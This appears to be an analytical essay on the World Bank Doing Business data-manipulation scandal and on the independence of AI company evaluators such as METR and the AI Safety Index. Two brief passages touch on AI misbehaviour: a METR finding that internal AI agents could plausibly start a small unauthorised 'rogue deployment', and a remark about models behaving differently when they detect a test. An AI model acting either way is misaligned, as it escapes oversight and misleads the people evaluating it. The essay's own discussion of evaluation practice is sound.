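The internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team. Nine reported direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight of them said they had done so.

Fear explains much of this. Employees told Machen and colleagues that they couldn't challenge an order from the Bank's president or chief executive without risking their jobs. Many described Djankov as a bully, and some believed he had blocked their promotion or demoted them for refusing to do what he wanted. He had told a team meeting that he had contacts in the Bank's ethics office and would find out who complained about him. People on short-term contracts were in the weakest position, because some would lose the right to live in the United States if the Bank didn't renew their contracts. The team took its concerns to the unit's management only after Djankov had left.

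Unwritten rules made it harder to object. Djankov defended his decision on Azerbaijan by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an informal practice of not counting suspect reforms. Some colleagues denied that any such rule existed, and one manager recalled that the team had frozen Uzbekistan's data only after deciding collectively with several senior officials. Staff also believed that the Bank prohibited late changes to the method, but nobody could produce the rule.

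The team's ordinary checks didn't stop the changes either. Across three editions, the auditors counted 112 changes that the team made after circulating the draft within the Bank. None had documented approval from the unit's management. Nine also lacked a properly documented reason, and staff later reported those nine: three for China, two for Saudi Arabia, one for the United Arab Emirates and three for Azerbaijan. Five of the nine had passed the team's normal three-stage review, in which the reviewers were members of the same team and under the same pressure.

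The Bank also had a financial interest in some of the ranks. It sold advice to governments, including on how to improve their Doing Business results, and Saudi Arabia was an important client. In a speech there in January 2019, Djankov predicted that the advice would bring large gains. Employees who advised governments lobbied the Doing Business team to recognise those governments' reforms. Machen and colleagues warn that this could look like "pay-to-play", but they don't report any agreement to trade fees for a rank. Alfaro and colleagues call the arrangement an apparent conflict of interest. They add that 681 Bank projects, with $15.5 billion in lending, used Doing Business as a justification, a goal or a measure of success, so the Bank had reasons to welcome higher scores even where it wasn't selling advice.

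Paid advice explains the Saudi changes better than the Chinese ones. The investigators describe advisory projects for China too, but those began after the 2018 edition, when the Bank's leaders worked with Chinese officials to improve the country's results.

### What the investigators found, and what they inferred

The Bank's reviews had settled that staff changed the data improperly. Who wanted the changes, and why, is less certain:

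| | What the investigators found | What they inferred | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | His aides asked for the Hong Kong simulation. There was no proof that he ordered an improper change. | The aides were trying to bring about a result they believed he wanted. | He had asked to be kept informed, and the aides may have misunderstood. |
| Georgieva | She asked for the two-city simulation and later thanked two people for their help. | She wanted a better rank for China because of the capital campaign. | She rejected the findings about her role and denied involving Djankov. |
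| Djankov | He approved the altered Chinese data by email and gave the orders on Jordan and Azerbaijan. | He wanted to reward Saudi Arabia. | He denied revising the 2018 edition, and said the Saudi change began with two regional officials, who denied suggesting that Jordan be moved. |

The case against Georgieva depends partly on what she meant when she thanked two employees. The senior director said she thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean that he had helped to avoid angering China during the negotiations. On the weekend before publication, she collected a printed copy of the report from a manager's home and thanked the manager for helping to "resolve the problem" with China's rank. She had never visited that employee at home before, and told the investigators she couldn't recall why she had done so. These details show that she cared about China's rank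 and knew that someone had dealt with the problem, but not that she knew the new figures were improper.

Georgieva had become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2019. On the day the Bank released the investigation, the IMF (2021) published her reply, in which she said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role.

Machen and colleagues also state that their review doesn't imply any improper conduct by Chinese or other government officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their countries' rankings. At a dinner in October 2017, a Chinese official told Georgieva that she was "the responsible person" for ensuring that the report acknowledged China's reforms. An evaluator would hear such things from many governments, but this one was hard to ignore because the Bank needed China's support for something else.

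### Criticism of the investigation

Shanta Devarajan, the senior director, disputes how the investigators used his evidence. In Global Issues' *Stop New Washington Putsch* (2021), he calls the Chinese changes corrections of coding errors or judgement calls, and says he never felt pressured. He adds that Georgieva told him to give China credit for its reforms "without compromising the integrity of Doing Business", and that the lawyers left out those words, which support her account of what she wanted. But the investigators also report that he acknowledged "judgment calls" that pushed the data in a certain direction for geopolitical reasons. Both statements could be true if each call was arguable and all of them favoured China.

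Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the investigation a "hatchet job". Stiglitz (2021) argues that the supposed motive makes no sense, because China was the keenest supporter of the capital increase and the United States was the reluctant party, so a Bank that wanted the money should have lowered China's rank. This is a good objection to the claim that the Bank simply traded rank for capital, but a weaker one to the claim that its leaders wanted to avoid a quarrel with a major shareholder, since China could support the increase and still bargain over its share.

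Critics also attacked the investigation's procedure. Mark Weisbrot of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, another Washington think tank, said in a press release that the firm had stated in writing that Georgieva was not a subject of the investigation. Georgieva complained that she couldn't check the notes of her interview or respond to the passages about her before the Bank published them. If these complaints are right, the inferences about her motives call for more caution, but the evidence from the emails and the altered data is little affected.

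The IMF's board discussed the matter at eight meetings. On 11 October 2021 it concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role, and it reaffirmed its full confidence in her, The National (2021) reported. The United States and Japan, the Fund's two largest shareholders, had warned against expressing confidence too early, according to BusinessLIVE's *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary* (2021). In *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen’s Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021), the U.S. Treasury maintained that the investigation had raised legitimate concerns but also referred to the lack of further direct evidence. The board was deciding whether Georgieva should keep her job, and its conclusion did not change the Bank's corrections to China's data.

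### Chile and the changes of method

Chile's case is harder to judge, because its rank fell a long way but nobody has shown that anyone intended the fall. Chile ranked 34th in 2014, the year the socialist Michelle Bachelet began her second term as president. It then fell to 41st, 48th and 57th before recovering to 55th in 2018, according to BusinessLIVE (2018).

In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that business conditions had not worsened under Bachelet by the measures the Bank used before it changed its method. He apologised to Chile, and the newspaper reported that he thought political motives might have tainted the ranking. Bachelet demanded an investigation. The ranking's former director, the Chilean economist Augusto López-Claros, told Quartz it was "wholly without merit" to claim that the changes had targeted Chile. Four days after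 the interview appeared, Romer wrote in *My Unclear Comments about the Doing Business Report* that he had seen no sign of manipulation. He said the Bank had changed its methods "for solid reasons" but should have explained better why Chile fell.

There is good evidence that changes in method moved Chile's rank. Mother Jones' *Paul Romer Explains the “Doing Business” Ranking FUBAR* (2018) reports that when Romer recalculated the rank with the older method, Chile fell under Bachelet's conservative predecessor and stayed fairly flat under her. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, used a fixed method and a fixed set of countries for 2006 to 2018, and also attribute the swings to changes in method, with almost no change in Chile's laws. The Center for Global Development was less impressed by Romer's recalculation, because his ranks differed from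 the official ones by only about ten places at most. But differences of that size could still create a false fall of 20 places, if the official rank was ten places too high at the start of a president's term and ten too low at the end.

The Bank then commissioned the audit by Morck and Shou, two finance researchers at the University of Alberta. They traced the 2015, 2016 and 2017 scores of Chile and 12 other economies back to the original questionnaires and found no altered figure. When the Bank introduced a new method, it also recalculated the previous year's scores, so the two could measure what the new method alone did to each country:

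| Edition | Average country | Chile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| 2016 | −1.1 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| 2017 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

Over the three editions Chile lost 0.4 points more than the average country. If scores near Chile were spaced like those near China, that would be about four places, far fewer than the 23 Chile fell between 2014 and 2017. The comparison may understate the effect on Chile's rank, which depended on countries with similar scores rather than on the average. If those countries gained from a new method while Chile lost, Chile could drop many places.

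The individual changes to the method also make it less likely that someone set out to hurt Chile. A new measure of credit rules cut Chile's score on that topic from 68.8 to 50.0, but in the same edition a new measure of insolvency rules raised its score on that topic from 31.5 to 47.0, a much larger gain than the average country's. Someone trying to hurt Chile would have had little reason to introduce the insolvency measure.

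Morck and Shou asked the Bank's staff about every major change of method and found each justification reasonable. That makes deliberate bias less likely, though staff can usually give a good reason for a change they wanted anyway. Sandefur and Wadhwa also doubt there was a conspiracy. They argue that staff could see how a new measure would affect the ranks, and would surely have reconsidered one that put Chile first. On this view, staff look hardest at results that surprise them, so the ranking moves towards what they already believed. Similarly, Jordan's first place seemed wrong to Djankov before anyone had found an error in its data.

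The audit also described the reviews of the data as so thorough that manipulation for one country was "exceedingly improbable". But it covered editions up to 2017, and when it appeared in June 2018 the Bank had already published the next edition, in which China's data had been altered. Nobody outside the Bank could see that at the time. Georgieva had written to Chile's finance minister in January to defend the rankings against Romer's criticism. The auditors may well have been right about Chile, but they were too confident in the reviews.

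### The end of Doing Business

The Bank paused the report in August 2020, two months after staff had reported the altered data. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) acknowledged that the changes were inconsistent with the Bank's own method. In December the World Bank (2020) announced corrections for the four countries and still expected to publish the next edition within months, but it never did.

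Alfaro and colleagues finished their review on 1 September 2021. They wanted the Bank to keep collecting the data but stop publishing the overall score and the ranks, because ranking countries invited outside interference and conflicts of interest. China's case supports their recommendation, because without a ranking China would have had no fall from 78th to 85th to avoid. Governments could still have pressed the Bank over single indicators, but they would have gained less from a change of 0.8 points.

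The Bank went further than the panel advised and discontinued Doing Business on 16 September, the day it released the WilmerHale investigation. "Trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital," the World Bank (2021) explained, and it promised a new approach to assessing business conditions. Eight days earlier, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group had sent managers a draft evaluation of the ranking. Because the ranking had been discontinued, the group turned its recommendations into lessons for using other global indicators.

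## How independent the graders of AI companies and governments are

The World Bank needed China's support when it changed the data behind China's score. Nobody has documented a similar change at an organisation that grades AI companies or governments, but some of these organisations also rely on those they grade. An evaluator's independence depends on what it could lose by giving a low grade. A company can stop paying for tests, withhold its models and documents, or go to court. A government can do all of that and also withdraw political support.

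An evaluator that campaigns on AI can lose more by giving a high mark than a low one, because good news about the companies makes its cause look less urgent. Independence is also different from accuracy, since an evaluator can be wrong when it has nothing to lose or right about a company it depends on.

### Who pays

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, says it is funded mainly by donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and can't accept gifts from employees of companies that build the most advanced models. But it does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided tokens. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew its tokens would also raise the cost of METR's other work.

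Evaluators and AI companies also want to hire the same people. Barnes, who founded METR, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. An employee who might want a job at one of those companies has a reason not to offend it. This is only a risk, and there is no public case of it softening a report.

Some other testers take money from the companies they test. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that payments from developers limited the independence of outside testing at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Other companies disclosed too little about how free their testers were to publish. The institute now surveys companies about their outside testers' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. A paid test can still be accurate, but readers can take the payment into account only if they know about it.

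In January 2025 a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's test made up of very hard math problems, under a contract that delayed disclosure of the funding. He said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

The Future of Life Institute has ties to two of the companies it grades. Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Institute, as the lead investor in its first major funding round in 2021. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave the Institute $10 million in 2015, but xAI now has an F, so the gift has not visibly helped it. The tie to Anthropic is more of a concern because Anthropic has come first in every edition. However, outside reviewers give the grades, and SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also rank Anthropic first.

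### What access costs

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about what an evaluator gives up in exchange for access to a company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

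That finding isn't flattering, and the companies had no right to veto it. Under some earlier arrangements, METR needed their approval before publishing. In 2026, METR sent them a draft a week ahead as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response.

The companies could still redact or anonymise their own private information, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also withdraw unannounced at any point before they approved the use of their information, and those with the worst results have the most reason to do so. Suppose eight companies enter such a process, the tester finds a serious problem at four of them, and two of those four withdraw. The public then reads about six companies, two of which have a serious problem, so the rate appears to be a third instead of a half.

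METR also held back in ways that no contract required. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question, as most careful authors would. But it also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, which are the comparisons a ranking makes. It attributes such choices partly to its need for good working relationships. So the outsiders with the best view of the companies' internal models avoid ranking them, which leaves the ranking to organisations that work mostly from public documents.

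A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That is probably right, but METR must have some bargaining power, since it obtained better terms than before. Companies can use an outside test to reassure customers and legislators, and the AI Safety Index gives them credit for having one.

Outsiders can't see all of these relationships. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". METR applies these levels to information about its funding and its relationships with companies, as well as to technical secrets. Anyone who handles unreleased models would find such rules hard to avoid.

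The Future of Life Institute has less to lose if a company ignores its survey, because it can still grade the company from public material. In July 2026, the five companies that replied averaged 1.83 points and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. Low grades may discourage companies from replying, but it is at least as likely that companies get low grades because they are secretive. xAI stopped replying after getting a D, while Z.ai kept replying after getting an F.

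### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a nonprofit founded by Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy also delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode then had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, California's AI transparency law.

Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his legal battle with OpenAI over the company's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest, and that subpoenas are a normal way to gather evidence (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, described the aim as "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" (The Decoder,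 *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

Calvin called OpenAI's subpoena intimidation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his reply that Musk doesn't fund Encode and has never spoken with the group. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and OpenAI hadn't responded by October.

It was fair for OpenAI to ask who funded Encode, since readers would want to know if a competitor had secretly paid for criticism of OpenAI. But OpenAI also subpoenaed Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a law it had tried to weaken, and it didn't need those to identify Encode's funders. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the subpoena his group received in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee it had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.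 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI also subpoenaed the Index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, which was one of at least seven nonprofits to receive subpoenas from the company (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A large nonprofit could pay such a bill, but it would be a serious problem for a lone evaluator like Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch.

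These subpoenas concerned a lawsuit and a law, not grades, and they don't seem to have made the Index less critical. In July 2026 its reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, and the Institute told the company to stop letting its leaders override its safety advisers.

The opposite worry is that a reviewer whose organisation had received a subpoena might mark OpenAI down. There is no evidence that Revanur did. OpenAI's score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 in the first edition after the subpoenas, and it has stayed second. One reviewer's grudge would also have a limited effect. If four reviewers graded each domain, and one of them marked OpenAI a full letter too low in all six, its overall score would fall by

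1.0 / 4 = 0.25 points.

In July 2026 OpenAI was 0.27 ahead of Google DeepMind, so it would still have come second, though only just.

### When the government does the testing

The US government doesn't publish a ranking of AI companies, but it tests their models, and evaluators can use the existence or results of those tests as evidence. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

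In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the tests would take place in classified environments. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations and renegotiated older partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, nominally an independent division of the department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

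The new name and reporting line bring the testers closer to officials who have other business with the same companies, though they don't show that anyone has changed a test result. In 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, and then in June the Commerce Department ordered it, on national security grounds, to suspend its newly released Fable 5 model. A government with such disputes might want a bad result for one company or a good one for another. Classified testing would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the testers had complied.

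The rules are also secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework still hadn't been released. The libertarian Cato Institute objected almost at once, in Londoño's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026).

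The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued to obtain the Trump administration's AI testing framework, the names of the "trusted partners" under it, its legal basis, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The government reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

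Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited three exemptions for it, which protect classified material, information that another law keeps secret, and internal advice and drafts. The third exemption is surprising because an official had reportedly described the framework as complete.

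Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon might itself help someone build one. But publishing the names of the partners and the terms for companies would carry much less of that risk, and without this information outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally.

This would have mattered even more if California had accepted OpenAI's proposal for SB 53. While legislators were negotiating the bill, the company urged the state to count developers as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. Calvin argued that this could exempt most of the major developers. An agreement with a body like CAISI would then have replaced duties that a state could check.

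### Advice to ranked governments

Oxford Insights has advised at least one government that it ranks, Uzbekistan's. This resembles the World Bank's conflict of interest over Saudi Arabia. There is no public evidence that the work affected Uzbekistan's score, and the government didn't mention a fee in its account of the work.

Oxford Insights would also find it harder than the Bank did to favour a client unnoticed, because many of its indicators use data published by other organisations. It has more room for judgement where its own researchers read a country's strategies and laws.

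However, an adviser can help a client rise in the ranking without changing the data. A firm that designs an index knows best which missing document loses a country the most points. If it tells a client, that client may overtake a country with equally good policies that never hired the firm. The advice may also be good, and a government could learn much of it from the published method. To check for this advantage, an outsider would need a list of which ranked governments are clients and what they paid.

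National loyalty is another possible source of bias. The AGILE Index comes from a team in Beijing that scores China, and Oxford Insights scores the United Kingdom. Comparing indices offers some protection, since a country that does well only on the index produced at home would stand out.

### The Future of Life Institute's cause

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It also organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The July 2026 Index urges companies to honour their promises to pause and argues that self-governance is no longer enough. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Support us* says that Epoch doesn't lobby or advocate any stance on AI policy.

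The Institute's views also appear among its indicators. A company gets credit for endorsing the superintelligence statement, and for answering the Institute's own survey. Another indicator covers whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another its stance on safety legislation. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain equally, full marks instead of none on all four would be worth

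4 × 4.3 / (10 × 6) ≈ 0.29 points.

The statement accounts for 0.07 of that. The domain on existential safety matters more, because it makes up a sixth of the total and no company does well in it. One way to test the effect of the Institute's cause is to leave that domain out, and then to leave out Information Sharing as well. The averages below use the printed letters, which slightly understate the scores:

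| Company | All six domains | Without Existential Safety | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The order is the same in every column, so the Institute's cause doesn't decide who comes first or last. It does affect how bad the whole industry looks. Anthropic's exact score of 2.66 means that its six domain scores add up to 15.96. Its D+ for Existential Safety stands for something between 1.3 and 1.7, so the other five domains average at least

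(15.96 − 1.7) / 5 = 2.85,

which is a B-. Without that domain, the Institute could no longer report that no company had scored above a C+. Someone who thinks a loss of control over AI is the most important risk will want the domain in, and someone who thinks it is far-fetched will want it out. The Institute prints the domains separately, so both can make their own calculation.

The Institute's main defence is that outside experts give the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", and that they grade against absolute standards, using evidence published in the report's appendix.

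Using outside reviewers prevents the Future of Life Institute's staff from choosing the grades themselves. But the Institute chooses the reviewers, and it could get low marks without pressuring anyone by picking people who already share its concerns. Several of them clearly do. The Index's web page quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, calling the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Stuart Russell says there that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Krueger and Russell may have drawn these conclusions from the evidence rather than started with them, and a panel without anyone worried about AI would leave out many of the people who know most about its risks. Giving the same grading sheets to a panel selected by someone else would show how much the choice of reviewers matters, but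 nobody has done this.

The conflict check is harder to assess because the Institute's methodology doesn't define a conflict. Revanur may have no financial interest in any of the companies, but her organisation, Encode, worked on SB 53, and the Index grades companies partly on how they respond to such laws. The Institute assigns reviewers to domains by expertise and doesn't publish who graded which domain, so readers can't tell whether she graded OpenAI on its opposition to a law that Encode had supported.

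Evaluators who use absolute standards still have to decide how strict to make them, and this is where their outlook has the most influence. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also gave every company low marks, but this is weaker support for the Index's grades than it seems, since both care about the same catastrophic risks. The Index also uses evidence from both, including AI Lab Watch's record of companies' published safety research.

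The published evidence is the best part of the defence. A company that thinks the Institute has misreported its whistleblowing policy can point to the passage, and a reader can look up the benchmark results the reviewers saw. Neither can check how the reviewers got from the evidence to a grade, because the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

There is a good reason for that. An academic who gives a company an F may later want its data, its funding or jobs there for students, and can be more honest if the company doesn't know who gave the mark. But confidentiality also hides a reviewer who is unfair. Suppose six reviewers give a company a C in some domain and the seventh, who has quarrelled with it, gives an F. The average is

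(6 × 2.0 + 0) / 7 = 1.71,

and the printed grade is a C-. A reader who saw all seven marks would notice the outlier and ask about it, but a reader who sees only the C- has no reason to.

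## Ways to rank with less distortion

The Future of Life Institute could expose an unfair reviewer by publishing every mark for each domain anonymously. In the example of six Cs and one F, readers would see the F at once and could also work out a margin of error. The seven marks average 1.71 with a standard error of 0.29, so a company that averaged 1.8 in the same domain wouldn't be clearly better. A company might still guess who gave the F, especially in a domain that few reviewers grade.

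That remedy takes little effort and deals with hidden bias and false precision. Remedies for gaming, neglect and political pressure take more effort, and some make another distortion worse.

### How certain a rank is

Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009), in *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, re-estimated three well-known country indices: Doing Business, Freedom House's ratings of political freedom, and the United Nations' Human Development Index. They used a latent variable model, which treats a country's true quality as unobserved and each indicator as an imperfect sign of it. The model gives each country a range of plausible scores, and therefore of plausible ranks. The three economists criticized the usual scores, rather than the indicators, for ignoring uncertainty and stressing differences between countries that are mostly alike. They called ranking each country above the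 next under these conditions "a rather courageous activity".

A simpler calculation shows the size of the problem. In China's part of the 2018 Doing Business table, each place was worth about 0.11 points. Suppose every score has a standard error of 1 point, which is an invented figure. The gap between two scores then has a standard error of √2, or about 1.41, and the chance that the higher-ranked country really is better depends on how far apart the two are:

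| Places apart | Gap in points | Chance that the higher-ranked country is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.77 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 78% |
| 20 | 2.20 | 94% |

If the standard error were only 0.2 points, a gap of four places would be as convincing as a gap of 20 places is here. Readers can't tell how convincing a gap is unless the evaluator estimates the standard error and publishes it.

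Publishing the uncertainty in a ranking may not change how people use the ranks. According to the University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance*, a study led the World Bank to present its rankings with slightly less certainty. In 2017, Chinese officials still cared about a difference of a few places in the rankings.

### Bands and pass marks

An evaluator can also publish bands instead of ranks. If the World Bank had sorted the 190 economies in the 2018 edition into fifths, China would have been in the third fifth at either 78th or 85th, so there would have been no published fall to prevent. But 78th is only two places below the second fifth, and officials might have pressed for those two places instead. Bands reward small changes only near their edges. English ambulance trusts faced a similar cutoff in the form of a target time, and their recorded times clustered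 just below it.

Grouping countries into fifths still ranks them, because one country can enter the top fifth only if another leaves. With a fixed pass mark, any number of countries or companies can pass, so a company could share a good safety method with a competitor without risking its own result.

The difficulty is where to put the mark. With a pass mark of 2.0 on the AI Safety Index, three of the nine companies would have passed in July 2026, and Google DeepMind would have done so with 2.01. If one of seven reviewers had marked DeepMind a full letter lower in a single domain, its score would have dropped by

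1.0 / (7 × 6) ≈ 0.024 points,

and it would have failed. Anthropic, at 2.66, would have had no reason to improve, while xAI, at 0.65, might have thought the mark out of reach. Letter grades soften this by setting several marks. The Institute already prints letters, so it could drop the decimals and list companies alphabetically within each letter. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would then share a D- with no order between them.

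### The argument over dropping ranks

In 2013 an independent panel led by Trevor Manuel, South Africa's planning minister, advised the World Bank to "make a clean break" with ranking countries in Doing Business. The panel thought the results might mislead and were sometimes not objective (Devpolicy Blog, *A clean break from Doing Business rankings*, 2013). It also warned that the rankings created perverse incentives for governments (Providence Business News, *World Bank is told to dump rankings from Doing Business report*). It called whether to keep the overall table "the most important decision the Bank faces" on the report (IPS News). The panel still wanted the Bank to continue the publication and keep separate rankings for each indicator (Associated Press, *World Bank urged to scrap 'Doing Business' index*).

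The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had seen a preliminary version and commented on it in a statement about two weeks before the final one came out (World Bank, 2013). He said it was "indisputable" that Doing Business had been an important catalyst for reform, and that "rankings have been part of its success". He also said that client countries were demanding the Bank's work on business conditions.

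Two months before, the Center for Global Development's *The Doing Business Rankings* (2013) had argued more fully for repairing the ranks instead of scrapping them. To change a policy, a minister has to win over other agencies, legislators, civil society and the press. A simple number helps with that, and without one anyone can block a reform with "a blizzard of detail". Modi's use of India's rank to push his own officials and the states fits this argument well. Sandefur and Wadhwa, at the same think tank, later took the opposite side.

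Dropping the ranks would probably have led to somewhat less reform, judging by the modest effects that Doshi and colleagues estimated, but their evidence is weak because they had no unranked countries for comparison. The pace of reform since the World Bank stopped ranking countries in 2021 would be a second test, but the pandemic makes it hard to interpret.

Separate rankings for each indicator would keep some of the pressure on governments and companies and give them less to gain from manipulating any one table, but each table would be easier to manipulate. In Doing Business, for example, one extra point on the 20-point credit checklists raised the score for that topic by five points and the overall score by only half a point.

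### Audits, open data and tests

Audits deter false reporting if the chance of discovery times the penalty exceeds the gain. If a false test score is worth $50,000 to a school and auditors have a one in ten chance of finding it, the penalty has to be more than $500,000. Some law schools gave US News a higher median than they gave their accreditor, which suggests that penalties matter.

Auditors also have to look in the right place. Bank staff altered three data points for China in the 2018 edition. Auditors who checked a random tenth of all the data would have had a

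1 − 0.9³ = 27%

chance of finding at least one of them. But staff made only about 37 changes per edition after circulating the draft, and an auditor could check every one of those. Machen and colleagues accordingly recommended stronger safeguards for late changes, along with routine audits by people outside the team. They also suggested opening the underlying data to outside researchers after each edition. Open data costs an evaluator little and lets someone like Michael Thaddeus, who recounted Columbia's class sizes, work unpaid. It can't cover confidential material, such as a company's internal whistleblowing records, which only an auditor with access could check.

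Tests and surveys of users are harder to influence than documents. A government can rewrite a law in a week, but it can't easily change what thousands of firms report about their permits. An AI evaluator can test the model that customers get by buying access under an ordinary account. This prevents the company from substituting a special version, which Meta did on Arena. Testing costs more than reading policies, and buying access this way doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

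### What the World Bank changed in Business Ready

The World Bank launched Business Ready, the successor to Doing Business, in 2024. *Business Ready 2025* (2025), the latest edition, covers 101 economies, about twice as many as the first, and the Bank plans to publish an edition covering 164 by the end of 2026. It scores ten topics, from business entry to insolvency, and three pillars: the rules firms must follow, the public services that support them, and how easily firms can comply in practice.

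Almost 5,000 experts and 58,000 firms supplied the data, or about 50 experts and 570 firms per economy. Doing Business had often relied on one or two experts per topic. The average economy scores 66 out of 100 for its rules but only 54 for its public services, a gap that an index of laws alone would not show. In 2021, an outside panel had told the World Bank that Doing Business left out most of the public goods that governments provide to firms.

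Georgia is one of eight economies in the top fifth on all three pillars. Critics had accused it of aiming its reforms at the Doing Business ranking, and this result is some evidence that the reforms had substance. However, the new data date from 2024, long after Georgia's fast climb.

The Bank adopted most of the remedies that its investigators and reviewers had proposed, though not all:

| Remedy | What Business Ready does |
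|---|---|
| No overall rank | Publishes pillar and topic scores, and sorts economies into fifths |
| Written methods | Publishes a methodology handbook and a manual |
| Open data | Publishes detailed data and tools for reproducing the results |
| Limits on changing data | Lets only the experts who gave an answer change it |
| Separation from paid advice | Partial, because it can share staff with a unit that does studies for paying governments |

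The last two rows draw on the World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025), which sets the rules for a sister unit that compares cities within a country.

The rule on answers would have barred the group that unlocked China's data in 2017 from editing any of it. The rule also stops staff from correcting an answer they have good reason to think false, for example because a government has coached the lawyers who gave it. As a check, Business Ready has experts nominated by the government fill in the same questionnaires, but that is little use when the government is doing the coaching. In the sister unit, staff may change an answer if they have hard evidence and document the change. That rule gives more accurate results, provided someone outside the team reads the documentation.

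The separation from paid advice is weaker. Governments usually request the city studies and can pay for them through Reimbursable Advisory Services, the kind of contract the Bank had with Saudi Arabia. The client has a say in which topics and cities the unit covers, and the timetable takes account of the country's political cycle. Managers can move staff and money between the two units, which also compare their data for cities that both cover. The manual requires staff to disclose their other assignments and to take no instructions from governments, and there is no sign that a client has received a better score. But the units still work closely together, although Machen and colleagues had recommended safeguards to keep research staff away from work for clients.

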